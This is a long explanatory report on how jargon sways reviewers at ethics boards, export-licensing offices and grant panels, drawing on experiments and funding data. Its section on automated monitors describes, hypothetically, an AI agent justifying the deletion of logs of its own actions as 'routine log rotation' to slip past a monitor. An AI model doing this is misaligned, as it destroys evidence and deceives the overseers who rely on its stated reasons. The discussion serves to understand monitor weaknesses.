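# How Technical Language Affects the Review of Risky Proposals, and Which Screening Practices Carry Over to AI

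## What review bodies decide and how technical language can mislead them

People who want to do certain kinds of risky work must first get permission. A doctor who wants to test a new drug on volunteers needs the approval of an ethics committee. A company that wants to sell certain machine tools abroad needs an export licence, and a biologist who wants public money for work with a dangerous microbe needs a good score from a panel of other scientists. In each case the reviewers rely heavily on a description written by the applicant. The description is usually full of jargon, specialist terms that a reader outside the field cannot readily understand or check.

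Technical framing (describing a proposal in specialist terms, whether or not the description is accurate) sometimes helps risky work get past reviewers, perhaps because they would rather not look ignorant. In other settings it hurts the applicant or makes no measurable difference. Its effect now matters for AI as well, because developers use language models, programs that read and write text, to screen requests and actions that come with their own descriptions.

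### An ethics committee approves a trial

In the United States, the ethics committee that must approve research on human subjects is called an institutional review board, or IRB. Congress began to require IRBs in 1974, after the Tuskegee study. In that study, the Public Health Service observed hundreds of Black men, many with syphilis, and did not offer the sick ones penicillin even after it became the standard treatment. About 2,300 IRBs now operate in the country, most of them at universities, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Independent boards, which have no tie to any organisation that conducts or sponsors research, reviewed 48 percent of research on investigational drugs in 2021, up from 25 percent in 2012.

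*IRB membership* (2020), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires each institutional review board to have at least five members with varying backgrounds. The Department of Health and Human Services requires at least one member whose main concerns are scientific and at least one whose main concerns are not. When a doctor proposes a trial of a new drug, the members read its written plan, called the protocol, and related documents. If the trial has more than minimal risk, a majority of the board must meet, including a non-scientist. A single experienced member can review a low-risk study. The board may approve a study, require changes or turn it down.

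Before approving a study, board members must find, among other things, that it minimizes risks by using procedures "consistent with sound research design" and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge. East Carolina University's *Criteria for IRB Approval of Human Research* (2021) sets out these criteria from the federal rules. Both findings are hard to reach without some grasp of the science. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, describes a continuing debate over whether a board needs members who know the science of every project well enough to judge its value without a separate scientific review. He also notes that a few voices often dominate the discussion because of their authority, expertise or personality. So a non-scientist can attend the meeting, as the rules require, and still have little say on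 a technical point.

The board also judges a plan, usually without seeing the research carried out. It reviews riskier studies again at least once a year, but much of what it learns between reviews comes from the investigator. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2023), summarising GAO's findings, said that at least four of six independent IRBs had made no routine site visits.

### An export office classifies and licenses a machine

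The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, controls exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A company that wants to sell a computer-controlled milling machine abroad faces two decisions.

One decision is classification, which establishes which entry on the government's control list, if any, covers the machine. BIS's *Classify your item* describes three ways for exporters to find out: ask the manufacturer, classify the item themselves or ask BIS. An item that fits no entry is designated EAR99 and in most situations needs no licence. An exporter that classifies its own goods as EAR99 can therefore often export them without any official reviewing that classification.

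An exporter who does ask BIS for a classification must recommend one and explain the basis for it, so officials start from the applicant's proposed answer. BIS also wants brochures or "precise technical specifications" in support. The control list itself relies on the maker's information too. In eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online text, the machine-tool entry covers machines that can be equipped for numerical control "according to the manufacturer's technical specifications". Some of the limits concern repeatability, which is how closely a machine returns to the same position. Instead of testing every machine for this, a maker can measure five machines of a model and use their average as the model's stated value.

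The other decision is whether to grant a licence, and officials base it on much more than the product brochure. Under BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, they consider the item, its intended use, the reliability of each party to the sale and any available intelligence. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may also review the application. Each has 30 days to make a recommendation and is treated as having no objection if it makes none. Disagreements go up through a series of committees and can reach the President.

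Officials can also order a pre-licence check, which establishes who the buyer is and tests the statements in the application. This gives them an advantage over an IRB that never visits the clinic. But BIS still grants licences "in reliance on representations the applicant made", and warns that a false or misleading statement voids the licence. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) reports 37,943 licence applications processed in fiscal year 2023 and 1,509 end-use checks, including checks made after shipment. Even if every check had concerned a different application, they would have covered only about 4 percent. Reviewers also don't all see the same file. Officials at the other departments told GAO that they had sometimes recommended denial just to trigger the dispute process, because more information became available there.

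### A funder's panel scores a proposal

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, sends each grant application to a panel of scientists. In its orientation for reviewers, NIH (2025) tells them to score scientific merit and not to make funding recommendations, because an advisory council considers funding afterwards. A few assigned reviewers write critiques and give preliminary scores. At the meeting, the other members listen, ask questions and then score the application too.

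The panel asks whether the project is worth doing, whether the plan is sound and whether the team has the expertise and resources to carry it out. The rating for importance limits the overall score, so a trivial project cannot score well even with a rigorous plan. Danger is secondary to the quality of the science, but reviewers do consider protections for human subjects and the handling of biohazards, and concerns about these can worsen a score.

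Of the three bodies, the NIH review panel depends most on the applicant's text. NIH tells reviewers to "evaluate the application as it is presented", to focus on important issues rather than "technical minutiae", and not to expect detailed plans for every possible obstacle. This is sensible advice for judging merit, but it also makes reviewers somewhat less likely to question a vague passage.

NIH's *Progress on Implementation of the Simplified Review Framework* (2025) explains that the agency simplified its review for applications due from January 25, 2025, partly because reputation might bias the results. Reviewers now rate expertise and resources only as appropriate or as needing additions, and they may not add praise. When they judge the plan, they must assume the expertise is there and must not let a good track record excuse a weak method. These rules reduce the influence of a famous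 name, but it is harder to reduce the influence of impressive writing, because the panel has to read what the applicants wrote.

### False approvals and false refusals

A review body makes a false approval when it lets through a proposal it should have stopped, and a false refusal when it stops or flags one that should have gone through.

Suppose that an office receives 1,000 applications, of which 20 are dangerous. Its staff give each one a suspicion score based on the paperwork and refuse everything above a cutoff. With a low cutoff, they catch 18 of the 20 dangerous applications but also refuse 200 of the 980 harmless ones. After complaints, they raise the cutoff and refuse only 30 harmless applications, but they also catch only 10 dangerous ones. Moving the cutoff trades one error for the other because some dangerous applications look more innocent on paper than some harmless ones. The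 office needs better information or better readers to reduce both errors at once.

Explosives detectors work the same way. The control list's entry for them covers equipment that sounds an alarm at a "design or operator-selected level of sensitivity". An airport that raises the sensitivity will miss fewer bombs but search more harmless suitcases.

This also explains why critics can make opposite complaints about the same system. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* reports that critics have long described the system as too rigorous, not rigorous enough, or flawed in some combination of ways. Critics on both sides can be right about the same office. If its staff cannot tell good applications from bad ones very well, they will reject many good ones and approve many bad ones, however strict their standard is.

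Review bodies have options besides approval and refusal. An IRB can ask for changes, and BIS can attach conditions to a licence. BIS also notifies the exporter before denying a licence and allows 20 days for a reply. These steps make a mistaken refusal less harmful, but they also give the applicant another chance to explain the proposal in its own terms.

False approvals are harder to notice than false refusals. A company that loses a licence knows about it and can appeal, but a false approval may stay hidden until someone gets hurt or an investigator looks for it. GAO found that the two federal agencies that oversee IRBs had not assessed how well IRB reviews protect people, partly because no validated measure exists. Rosenfeld points out that testing this directly would require a comparison group of participants who faced research harms without any review. This is one reason research on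 this subject relies heavily on undercover tests, in which investigators submit fictitious applications.

### How jargon impresses, obscures and relabels

Technical language can push a reader towards a false approval in three different ways. The examples here are invented.

Technical language can impress reviewers. For example, an applicant might describe a plan to feed yoghurt bacteria to stressed mice as "multimodal interrogation of the gut–brain axis through targeted consortium engineering". A reviewer from another field cannot tell how much the phrase means, assumes the applicant must know the subject, and does not press the applicant about the lack of a control group. The phrase has worked as an authority cue, a sign of expertise that adds no evidence about the content.

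Jargon can also obscure risks. The protocol for a trial of a new epilepsy drug contains the sentence "A 28-day washout precedes randomisation." This means that patients will stop taking their seizure medicine for four weeks before the researchers randomly assign them to a treatment. The sentence is accurate and may not have been meant to hide anything, but a board member who reads past "washout" will miss what may be the most dangerous part of the trial.

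An applicant can also relabel work or goods by choosing a technical description that places them in a less strictly controlled category. Suppose a rule controls milling machines only if they can move along or around five axes at once. An exporter has such a machine, whose fifth axis is a spindle that tilts during cutting. The brochure calls it a "four-axis machining centre with adjustable tool head", so the machine goes into a less strictly controlled category.

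These problems need different remedies. A plain-language summary would help the board member who missed the washout, but it would not help with the milling machine, because an official could understand every word of that brochure without realizing its description was false. To catch the error, someone would have to compare the description with the machine.

With relabelling, it also matters who chooses the label. Some research on people is exempt from IRB review. Under federal guidance, as GAO reports it, someone other than the investigator should decide whether a study is exempt. Exporters, by contrast, may classify their own goods. The 2026 US policy on pathogen research raises the same issue.

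### The honest use of jargon

Technical terms can also help reviewers. A neurologist who reads "washout" in an epilepsy protocol recognizes the warning from that one word, and might learn less from a friendlier sentence such as "we will pause usual treatment before the study begins." Technical terms are similarly useful for applying the control list to machines. Its notes count a tilting spindle as a rotary axis but exclude certain other moving parts, such as the systems that dress the wheel of a grinding machine. An engineer who reads "tilting spindle" in an honest specification can add up the axes at once and see which entry applies.

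A precise definition can work even when a chemical is relabelled. The control list gives many chemicals by name and registry number, but the control applies to any chemical with the same structural formula, whatever name or number the seller uses. Applying it still depends on someone finding out what the chemical is.

The same term can therefore expose a hazard to one reader and hide it from another, and an IRB, which must include both scientists and non-scientists, has both kinds of reader. Banning jargon would help the readers who don't understand it but take useful information away from those who do. Catching the hazard depends on someone on the body understanding the term and on the others listening when that person objects.

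### Automated monitors

An automated monitor is software, often a language model, that checks the requests people make to an AI system or the actions an AI agent takes, and flags or blocks some of them. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by running commands and using other software.

The monitor's position is much like the licensing official's, because the party seeking approval writes the account under review. A user who wants help with a hazardous experiment describes it and says what it is for. An agent that wants to delete files gives a reason, such as "routine log rotation", which is the ordinary clearing out of old records. If those files are the only record of what the agent did that morning, that description makes destroying evidence sound like routine maintenance.

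A monitor can sometimes read an agent's command as well as its stated reason, which is an advantage over the export official, who usually has the brochure but not the machine. But the command is also technical text written by the agent, so it could mislead the monitor too. The developer who sets the monitor's threshold must also balance the risk of letting dangerous requests through against that of blocking honest chemists and system administrators, whose ordinary work is full of alarming terms.

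## Experiments on how readers judge technical language

To test whether technical language impresses people, psychologists take a text, add technical words that contribute nothing to it, and compare how readers rate the two versions. Most of the readers have been students or people who do small paid tasks online. The added words raised the ratings a little in many of these experiments, but several attempts to repeat the results have failed. The effect seems to depend on how good the original text was and on what the reader already knows.

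### Irrelevant neuroscience

In 2008 Deena Weisberg and four colleagues published experiments that many researchers have since tried to repeat or explain. They took 18 findings from psychology and gave each a good and a bad explanation. One finding was the "curse of knowledge," the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad explanation was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which is circular because it only repeats the finding.

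The researchers then made a second version of each explanation by adding irrelevant neuroscience. For the curse of knowledge, they added that brain scans traced it to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. Even if this is true, it doesn't explain why people overestimate what others know.

Three groups rated how satisfying they found the explanations: 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) summarise the results in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*. All three groups preferred the good explanations to the bad ones. But adding neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of the bad explanations. It did not raise the experts' ratings of the bad explanations, and it lowered their ratings of the good ones.

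Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) report in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* that the irrelevant neuroscience appealed more strongly to the students than to the novices. This is a little surprising, since the students were studying neuroscience. Perhaps people learn to respect a field's vocabulary before they learn to question how others use it, but 22 students are too few to establish that.

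### A meaningless equation

*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) reports an experiment closer to real review work. Eriksson had moved from pure mathematics into social science and suspected that researchers there held mathematics in too much awe. The participants were 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees, mostly master's, recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They read in the instructions that conference organisers often have to pick the best research from short abstracts alone.

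Each person read two abstracts from well-cited papers and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One paper was about food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait, and the other was about how a criminal record affects black and white job seekers. Eriksson chose one of the two abstracts at random and added a sentence about a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with the equation $T_{PP} = T_0 - fT_0d_f^2 - fT_Pd_f$. The sentence came from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything else the symbols could stand for.

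On average, readers rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher than the other one, but the result varied by field of degree:

| Field of degree | Readers | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

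The 4.7-point advantage is small compared with the spread among readers, which had a standard deviation of 21 points. So a nonsense equation would seldom lift a poor abstract above an excellent one, but it could decide between two of similar quality.

Eriksson concluded that the effect was missing among people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine. The medical sample, with only 16 readers, is too small to show whether this is true for medicine. Its average of 3.0 is compatible both with no effect and with an effect as large as the social scientists'.

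Practice at reading research did not help. The equation raised ratings at least as much among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. Knowledge of mathematics probably protected the scientists, although Eriksson did not test anyone's mathematics and notes that the groups may have differed in other ways.

### Length, smaller parts or jargon

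The neuroscience versions in the 2008 experiments were longer than the plain ones, and people tend to prefer long explanations. In 2015, Weisberg and colleagues therefore padded some of the plain explanations with empty psychology and trimmed some of the neuroscience ones, so that they could compare texts of equal length. They showed these to 381 students and online workers. (The head counts here come from the paper's methods section. Its abstract gives lower ones.)

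On a scale from −3 to +3, explanations with neuroscience received an average rating of 0.34, compared with 0.11 for those without it. Long explanations averaged 0.34 and short ones 0.12. Length and neuroscience had separate effects, each only about an eighth of a standard deviation. The quality of the explanation had about three times as large an effect, with good explanations averaging 0.58 and bad ones −0.13.

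A small change in ratings can still lead people to choose badly. In a second experiment, 260 people saw a good and a bad explanation side by side and either picked the more satisfying one or called them equal. They picked the good one 63.5 percent of the time when neither mentioned the brain, and 72 percent of the time when both did. When only the bad explanation mentioned the brain, the figure fell to 51.7 percent. Students accounted for most of the drop, and some gave the brain references as a reason for their choice, though one online worker complained of "mumbo jumbo about the frontal lobes".

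For the third experiment, the researchers wrote one set of explanations in simple words, such as "brain scans", and another with as much jargon as possible, such as "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe". The 170 people who read them gave both sets an average rating of about 0.29. A group from the first experiment, who had read short explanations without any neuroscience, had given an average of −0.03. So mentioning the brain seemed to raise ratings by the same amount with or without technical terms. The comparison with the earlier group is weaker evidence than the rest, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two experiments.

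Brain images don't seem to explain the effect either. Farah and Hook (2013) reviewed the evidence in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"* and found little support for an early study's suggestion that such images sway readers. In four experiments with 385 college students, Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) found that irrelevant neuroscience text raised the ratings of both good and bad explanations, and that adding a brain scan to the text made no further difference.

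Another possibility was that readers like any explanation that refers to smaller parts or more basic processes, as neuroscience does for psychology. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016), in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, tested this with 24 phenomena from six sciences. For example, male anole lizards bob their heads to attract females, but also bob faster when another male is nearby. The good explanation was that the lizards are territorial and bob to threaten rivals. Another version added that aggressive behaviour goes with high levels of testosterone and other hormones. Experts confirmed that such additions explained nothing more, and the researchers kept the versions almost equal in length.

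The 259 readers gave an average rating of 1.26 to explanations that referred to a more basic science and 1.04 to those that did not. The difference is again about an eighth of a standard deviation. When the researchers looked at each science separately, only psychology showed a clear effect. In physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience the difference was in the same direction, while in social science the references to psychology lowered the ratings. The general preference for explanations in terms of smaller parts was therefore weak even in the experiment that introduced it.

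### The failed replications

Three experiments published in January 2025 failed to reproduce that preference. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, used materials and procedures that were similar, and in some cases identical, to those of the original studies. They preregistered all three experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data so that they could not later pick whichever analysis looked best. They suggest that technical additions to a text may have less influence than researchers had thought, and that the influence may be changing over time.

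The same group had looked for readers who might be more susceptible. *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes*, a conference poster by Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues (2023), reported no difference between politicised and neutral topics, or between conservative and liberal readers.

At least one other replication has failed. FORRT, an organisation that promotes open research, lists a 2023 attempt by Boyce and colleagues in its atlas of replications, under the entry *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*. They found no significant effect of referring to a more basic science (p = .376, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than a third of the time). But they also found no significant difference between good and bad explanations, a difference that was more than five times as large as the disputed one in the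 original experiment. An experiment that cannot clearly detect the larger difference is unlikely to detect the smaller one, so this failure counts for less than the three preregistered ones.

By contrast, a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, which Väth and colleagues summarise, found that neuroscience had a mild but highly significant effect on laypeople across 60 experiments with 13,800 participants. This does not necessarily contradict the 2025 failures. Neuroscience may slightly impress people when it appears in a psychology explanation, while chemistry in a biology explanation does not. The average may also be too high, because researchers are less likely to publish experiments that find nothing.

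Väth and colleagues added two studies, with mixed results. From 2008 to 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students at the University of Göttingen rated explanations of the curse of knowledge as part of a lecture. On a scale from −2 to +2, they gave the good explanation an average of 0.83 without the extra neuroscience sentence and 0.28 with it. The bad explanation scored close to zero either way. Results varied considerably from year to year, and a stable pattern appeared only after about 400 students, which is more than many published experiments in this field have had.

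Their other study was a preregistered online survey of 430 people, fewer than the 1,000 they had hoped for, ranging from teenagers without a school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Here the neuroscience did raise ratings among people with less expertise, and the effect shrank as expertise rose. In their statistical model, it disappears at roughly the level of a science degree, and among neuroscientists the neuroscience lowers ratings.

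Experts marked down the irrelevant neuroscience, but the survey gave no clear evidence that they were better than other people at telling a good explanation from a circular one. Some experienced academics gave high marks to "explanations" that only repeated the finding. In an earlier study by Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, experts did separate good explanations from bad ones, rating them 1.53 and −0.66 on average. Knowledge of a field seems to protect readers from the misuse of its vocabulary, but it is less certain that it helps them notice when an argument is empty.

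### Readers assume that jargon fills gaps

Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) ran nine preregistered experiments with 6,698 people for *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*. They began with an apparent contradiction in earlier research, where some studies found that jargon makes explanations more satisfying and others found that it makes them harder to understand. But the studies that asked how satisfying explanations were had usually added jargon to poor ones, while those that asked how comprehensible they were had replaced plain words with jargon in fairly complete ones.

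For example, one of their topics was why food waste in landfills increases greenhouse gas emissions. The circular explanation was that the waste goes through chemical changes that produce greenhouse gases, which doesn't explain what the changes are or how they make gas. The version with jargon was the same except that it named two of the changes, hydrolysis and acidogenesis. A chemist might learn something from these names, but most readers would learn nothing more about how the waste produces gas.

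The complete explanation filled in the steps. The waste breaks down into simpler molecules, which microbes turn into acids. Where there is no oxygen, bacteria then turn the acids into methane, a greenhouse gas. This explanation also had a version with the technical terms added.

The first three experiments, each with over 700 people, used explanations of other topics, such as why some candy gives off light when crushed. The explanations were circular, minimal (giving part of the mechanism) or complete. Readers rated each one from 1 to 7. The table shows the average rating without jargon and how much jargon changed it.

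| Explanation | Rating | Without jargon | Jargon added | Jargon in place of plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | Satisfaction | 2.81 | +0.68 | +0.40 |
| Circular | Comprehensibility | 4.25 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| Minimal | Satisfaction | 3.91 | −0.02 | −0.31 |
| Minimal | Comprehensibility | 4.82 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | Satisfaction | 4.40 | −0.08 | −0.39 |
| Complete | Comprehensibility | 5.23 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

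Changes of 0.10 or less are too small to distinguish from chance. Replacing plain words with jargon made circular, minimal and complete explanations harder to understand, but it made only the circular ones more satisfying.

Even then, adding jargon raised the score of a circular explanation only to about 3.5, less than halfway to the score of a complete explanation in plain words.

If jargon raised every proposal's score by the same amount, a review body could compensate with a higher cutoff. But if jargon raises only the weak proposals' scores, it narrows the gap between them and the strong ones, and moving the cutoff doesn't restore that gap. The evidence is divided on which effect occurs. Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon helped only circular explanations, whereas Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found that neuroscience helped good and bad explanations alike.

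To explain why unfamiliar words make an empty explanation more satisfying, Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers notice something is missing from a circular explanation and then assume that the jargon supplies it. For example, a reader who wonders how waste turns into gas would assume that "hydrolysis and acidogenesis" explains how.

In one experiment, 1,014 people judged how many gaps each explanation had. Adding jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by 0.80 points and made readers see fewer gaps in them. It had no measurable effect on satisfaction with complete explanations. In a statistical analysis, the fall in perceived gaps accounted for somewhat more than half of the rise in satisfaction.

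Another experiment used jargon made by scrambling the letters of real terms, so the landfill explanation mentioned "dryholysis and egenacidosis". Nobody could have learned any chemistry from these words, yet the 509 readers still found the explanation more satisfying and saw fewer gaps in it. The same thing happened when 1,012 people read invented terms in mock social media posts.

Readers' trust in writers who sound like experts cannot fully explain why jargon made incomplete explanations more satisfying. Jargon made the source seem more expert for complete explanations too, but it did not make those more satisfying. A reviewer who lets "targeted consortium engineering" pass may think highly of the applicant, but may also mistake the phrase for a description of a step that the proposal leaves out.

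The gap-filling account may also explain why, in the 2015 experiment, "fMRI scans" did no better than "brain scans". If any mention of the brain seems to supply the missing cause, a more technical name for the scans would add nothing. This is a guess, since nobody has tested the two sets of materials together.

Cruz and Lombrozo see some sense in these readers' judgments, since it is often reasonable to assume that a technical term means something to somebody. In their first three experiments, jargon also made people more inclined to consult an expert before deciding whether an explanation was true. That would be good on a review body with an expert to consult.

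### Asking readers to explain

If readers overlook a gap because they assume the jargon fills it, making them look for the missing step should weaken the effect. Cruz and Lombrozo tested this in two ways.

In one experiment, 1,026 people rated an explanation, spent at least 30 seconds answering a question about it, and rated it again. Only the complete explanations, not the circular ones, contained the answer. For example, people who had read that burning scented candles changes how bladder cells replicate had to say how the chemicals cause the change. Jargon raised the ratings of circular explanations by about 0.95 points before the question and about 0.55 points after it.

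In the other experiment, 512 people read and rated four circular explanations, two of which contained jargon, and then tried to explain the same things in their own words. When they rated the original explanations again, ratings fell by 0.42 points for those with jargon and rose by 0.13 for those without it. This reduced the advantage from jargon from roughly 1.1 points to 0.5.

Trying to explain the matter removed about half of the effect. The true figure could be lower, because the study had no group that rated the texts twice without explaining them, and a second look alone might have made some people more critical. People also rated each text before they explained it, so it is unknown whether the exercise would work better if readers did it before forming any opinion.

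By writing explanations, people also discovered what they had not understood. Beforehand, they expected to write better explanations of the topics they had read about in texts with jargon. But among the 374 people who made a proper attempt, fewer than a quarter of the explanations that followed a text with jargon used any of it. The people who left it out lowered their opinion of their own explanations the most.

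Another 421 people judged what these participants had written. They rated explanations that kept the jargon 0.92 points higher than explanations by people who had read a text without jargon. Explanations that dropped the original text's jargon were not rated clearly higher. Jargon can therefore impress a second reader who never sees the original text. This could matter on a panel such as NIH's, where a few assigned reviewers write critiques for the rest. If a reviewer repeats the applicant's terms without understanding them, colleagues may think the critique is informed. The researchers suggest that language models might also learn to add jargon, since they are trained on text that reflects what people like to read.

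### From rating an explanation to approving a proposal

The participants in these experiments rated explanations or abstracts and did not have to look for dangers, and the paragraph about landfills contained no hazard. The lower comprehensibility ratings suggest that jargon could keep a board member from seeing what a "washout" does to epilepsy patients, but none of the experiments tested whether readers overlook a risk or are misled by relabelling.

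The participants also had little at stake. Eriksson paid them 50 cents for about five minutes' work, and no patient would suffer if they were wrong. A reviewer who may have to answer for a harmful trial has more reason to read carefully, but may also be tired, have hundreds of pages to get through, and dislike asking a basic question in front of colleagues. An anonymous online survey reproduces none of these conditions, so jargon could affect a real committee less or more than it affected the participants.

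Raters worked alone and could not question the writer. They gave scores, whereas a review body must eventually approve or refuse a proposal. A rise of 0.68 points on a seven-point scale changes that decision only if the proposal was already near the cutoff. Cruz and Lombrozo say the consequences for real decisions are still largely unknown. They also expect different results from readers who doubt that the jargon is legitimate and relevant. Reviewers of risky proposals are supposed to have such doubts, but most of their applicants are real experts, so reviewers too have good reason to assume that an unfamiliar term means something.

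## Wording and funding decisions in real grant competitions

Research funders keep records of what applicants wrote and who got the money, so researchers can look for the effects of wording in real funding decisions. But the wording was not assigned at random. Applicants who write differently may also propose different projects, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the project.

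Reviewers in these competitions score proposals on merit rather than danger. If a panel funds a mediocre malaria project, it wastes money but nobody gets hurt. Grant data can therefore show whether wording sways expert reviewers, but not whether it keeps them from noticing a risk.

People often confuse three properties of a text: specialist vocabulary, promotional language, and general complexity. Readability formulas estimate complexity from things like the length of words and sentences, so they would rate "Knock out p53 in mice" as easy to read despite its specialist vocabulary. "Our groundbreaking study will transform a vital field" is promotional, but a layperson wouldn't have to look up any of its words.

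### Narrow and broad words

The closest thing to a test of specialist vocabulary comes from a Gates Foundation programme that gives $100,000 grants for new ideas in global health. Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray (2019), in *Is Blinded Review Enough?*, analysed 6,794 proposals that US researchers submitted to the programme between 2008 and 2017. The 132 reviewers did not see the applicants' names or confer with each other. They came from many scientific fields, and some worked in business or government. A reviewer typically received more than 100 proposals in a round and could rate one gold and up to five silver, leaving the rest unrated.

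Kolev and colleagues studied why women did worse in this competition, even though the proposals were anonymous. Women were about 15 percent less likely than men to get a silver rating from a reviewer and 20 percent less likely to get a gold one. The applicants' topics and publication records did not explain the gap.

The researchers then looked at the words in the titles and descriptions. They called a word "narrow" if it appeared much more often in some topics, such as malaria or newborn health, than in others, and "broad" if it appeared at similar rates in all of them. "Mosquito", "contraceptive" and "mucosal" were narrow, while "tool", "model" and "detection" were broad. Reviewers tended to give higher scores to proposals with broad words and lower scores to those with narrow ones. Women used more narrow words and fewer broad ones. When the researchers took word choice into account, the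 gap between men and women shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant.

Narrow words are those closely tied to a topic, and they are not necessarily jargon. "Community" and "health" counted as narrow, though everyone understands them, while "gene" counted as broad. Nobody tested whether the reviewers understood the words, so the result does not establish that jargon hurts applicants. The reviewers may have understood "mosquito" and preferred ideas that seemed useful for more than one disease. The result may also depend on having reviewers from many fields. NIH sends applications to specialists in the subject, who might react differently to narrow words.

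Kolev and colleagues also tracked applicants' later grants and publications. They scored each proposal on how closely its broad words matched the ones reviewers liked. Among 500 researchers who won a grant, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 20 percent fewer later NIH grants and 12 percent fewer articles in top journals, although the total number of articles was about the same. Avoiding the narrow words that reviewers disliked brought no consistent later advantage either. Kolev and colleagues suspect that reviewers believed broad claims too readily.

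The way winners are selected could also explain this result. If broad words help a proposal win, one that wins without them probably has another strength, such as a better idea. Winners with less appealing wording would then do better later, even if wording were unrelated to quality among all applicants. But this explanation also assumes that wording influenced the reviewers, so either way they seem to have given it too much weight.

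### Promotional words

*Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses a list of 139 promotional words, including "unique", "revolutionary" and "rigorous", that earlier researchers compiled from NIH grants. A word qualified if removing it or replacing it with a more neutral one would not change the information in the sentence.

They counted these words in the full text of successful and unsuccessful applications. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark, received 13,520 of the applications. The rest came from a single US university, with 2,649 sent to NIH and 561 to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research mainly outside medicine. About one word in 100 was promotional.

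At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, each one-percentage-point increase in the share of promotional words in a proposal was associated with 46 percent higher odds of funding, after controlling for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, age and gender. The estimated chance of success rose from 11 percent for the least promotional proposals to 21 percent for the most promotional. The pattern was similar in the combined data for NIH and NSF.

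These figures can give an exaggerated impression of the typical difference, since an extra percentage point would double the number of promotional words in an average proposal. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success*, report the raw averages for biomedical applications. At NIH, promotional words made up 0.93 percent of successful applications and 0.89 percent of unsuccessful ones. In a text of 5,000 words, that is a difference of two words. (This is not independent confirmation, because most of the same researchers drew on the same foundation and years.)

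Proposals with more promotional words also tended to be more innovative. Peng and colleagues estimated innovativeness from each proposal's bibliography, based on whether it combined earlier work that scientists rarely cite together. Each additional percentage point of promotional words was associated with an innovativeness score 1.4 points higher, where the median score was about 8. Among funded proposals, the more promotional ones also led to papers in journals with higher average citation rates. Perhaps scientists with unusual ideas describe them in stronger words, and reviewers learn something about how innovative a proposal is from its wording.

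However, the innovativeness score itself did not predict funding at the Novo Nordisk Foundation. If reviewers were using promotional words to find and reward innovative proposals, those proposals should have won more often. The data fit two possible explanations. Reviewers may want new ideas but be unable to recognise them, and so end up rewarding proposals described as new. Or bibliographies may be a poor guide to what is new, and reviewers may have seen something that the score did not capture.

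Peng and colleagues also ran what they call a computer-assisted experiment, in which they replaced promotional words with neutral synonyms and had a language model rate the tone of both versions. When they replaced all the promotional words, the model rated the tone as less positive in about nine out of ten NIH and NSF proposals. This is not very surprising, and it doesn't show how reviewers would have responded, since none read the altered proposals.

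### Complexity and uncommon words

The overall difficulty of the text seems to make little difference to whether a proposal wins funding. Peng and colleagues found a weak relationship or none between readability and funding. Kolev and colleagues averaged three readability formulas to estimate how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand each proposal in the Gates Foundation data. The typical proposal needed 16 years, roughly the end of a university degree, and more difficult proposals did not get higher or lower scores.

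Among applicants whom at least one reviewer had rated highly, each extra year of reading difficulty in the proposal went with about 3 percent more articles in top journals later. The reviewers in this competition ignored reading difficulty and rewarded a different feature of the writing, which did not predict later success.

*Writing Style in Abstract Linked to NSF Grant Payout* (Markowitz, 2019) describes an analysis of 7.4 million words from the abstracts of NSF grants awarded between 2010 and 2018. Grants whose abstracts used fewer common words tended to be larger, even though NSF asks for plain writing. Larger awards were also associated with longer abstracts, at a rate of $372 per additional word up to 681 words, and with more expressions of certainty, such as "definitely". But one kind of simple writing was also associated with larger awards, a story-like style with many pronouns.

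All of these projects had already won funding. If obscure vocabulary caused reviewers to reject half the applications that used it, the rejected ones would not appear in the data, and the funded ones could still have large budgets. The study therefore cannot show whether uncommon words help an application succeed. The link with money may also arise because projects with large budgets involve more equipment and techniques, and take more words to describe. Markowitz warns that the relationships may not be causal.

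### What reviewers do without the full proposal

Wording can only have a large effect if reviewers pay attention to the text. In the biomedical data, Qiu and colleagues found that applicants' academic records and earlier grants accounted for most of what their statistical model could explain about funding, while promotional words accounted for a smaller share.

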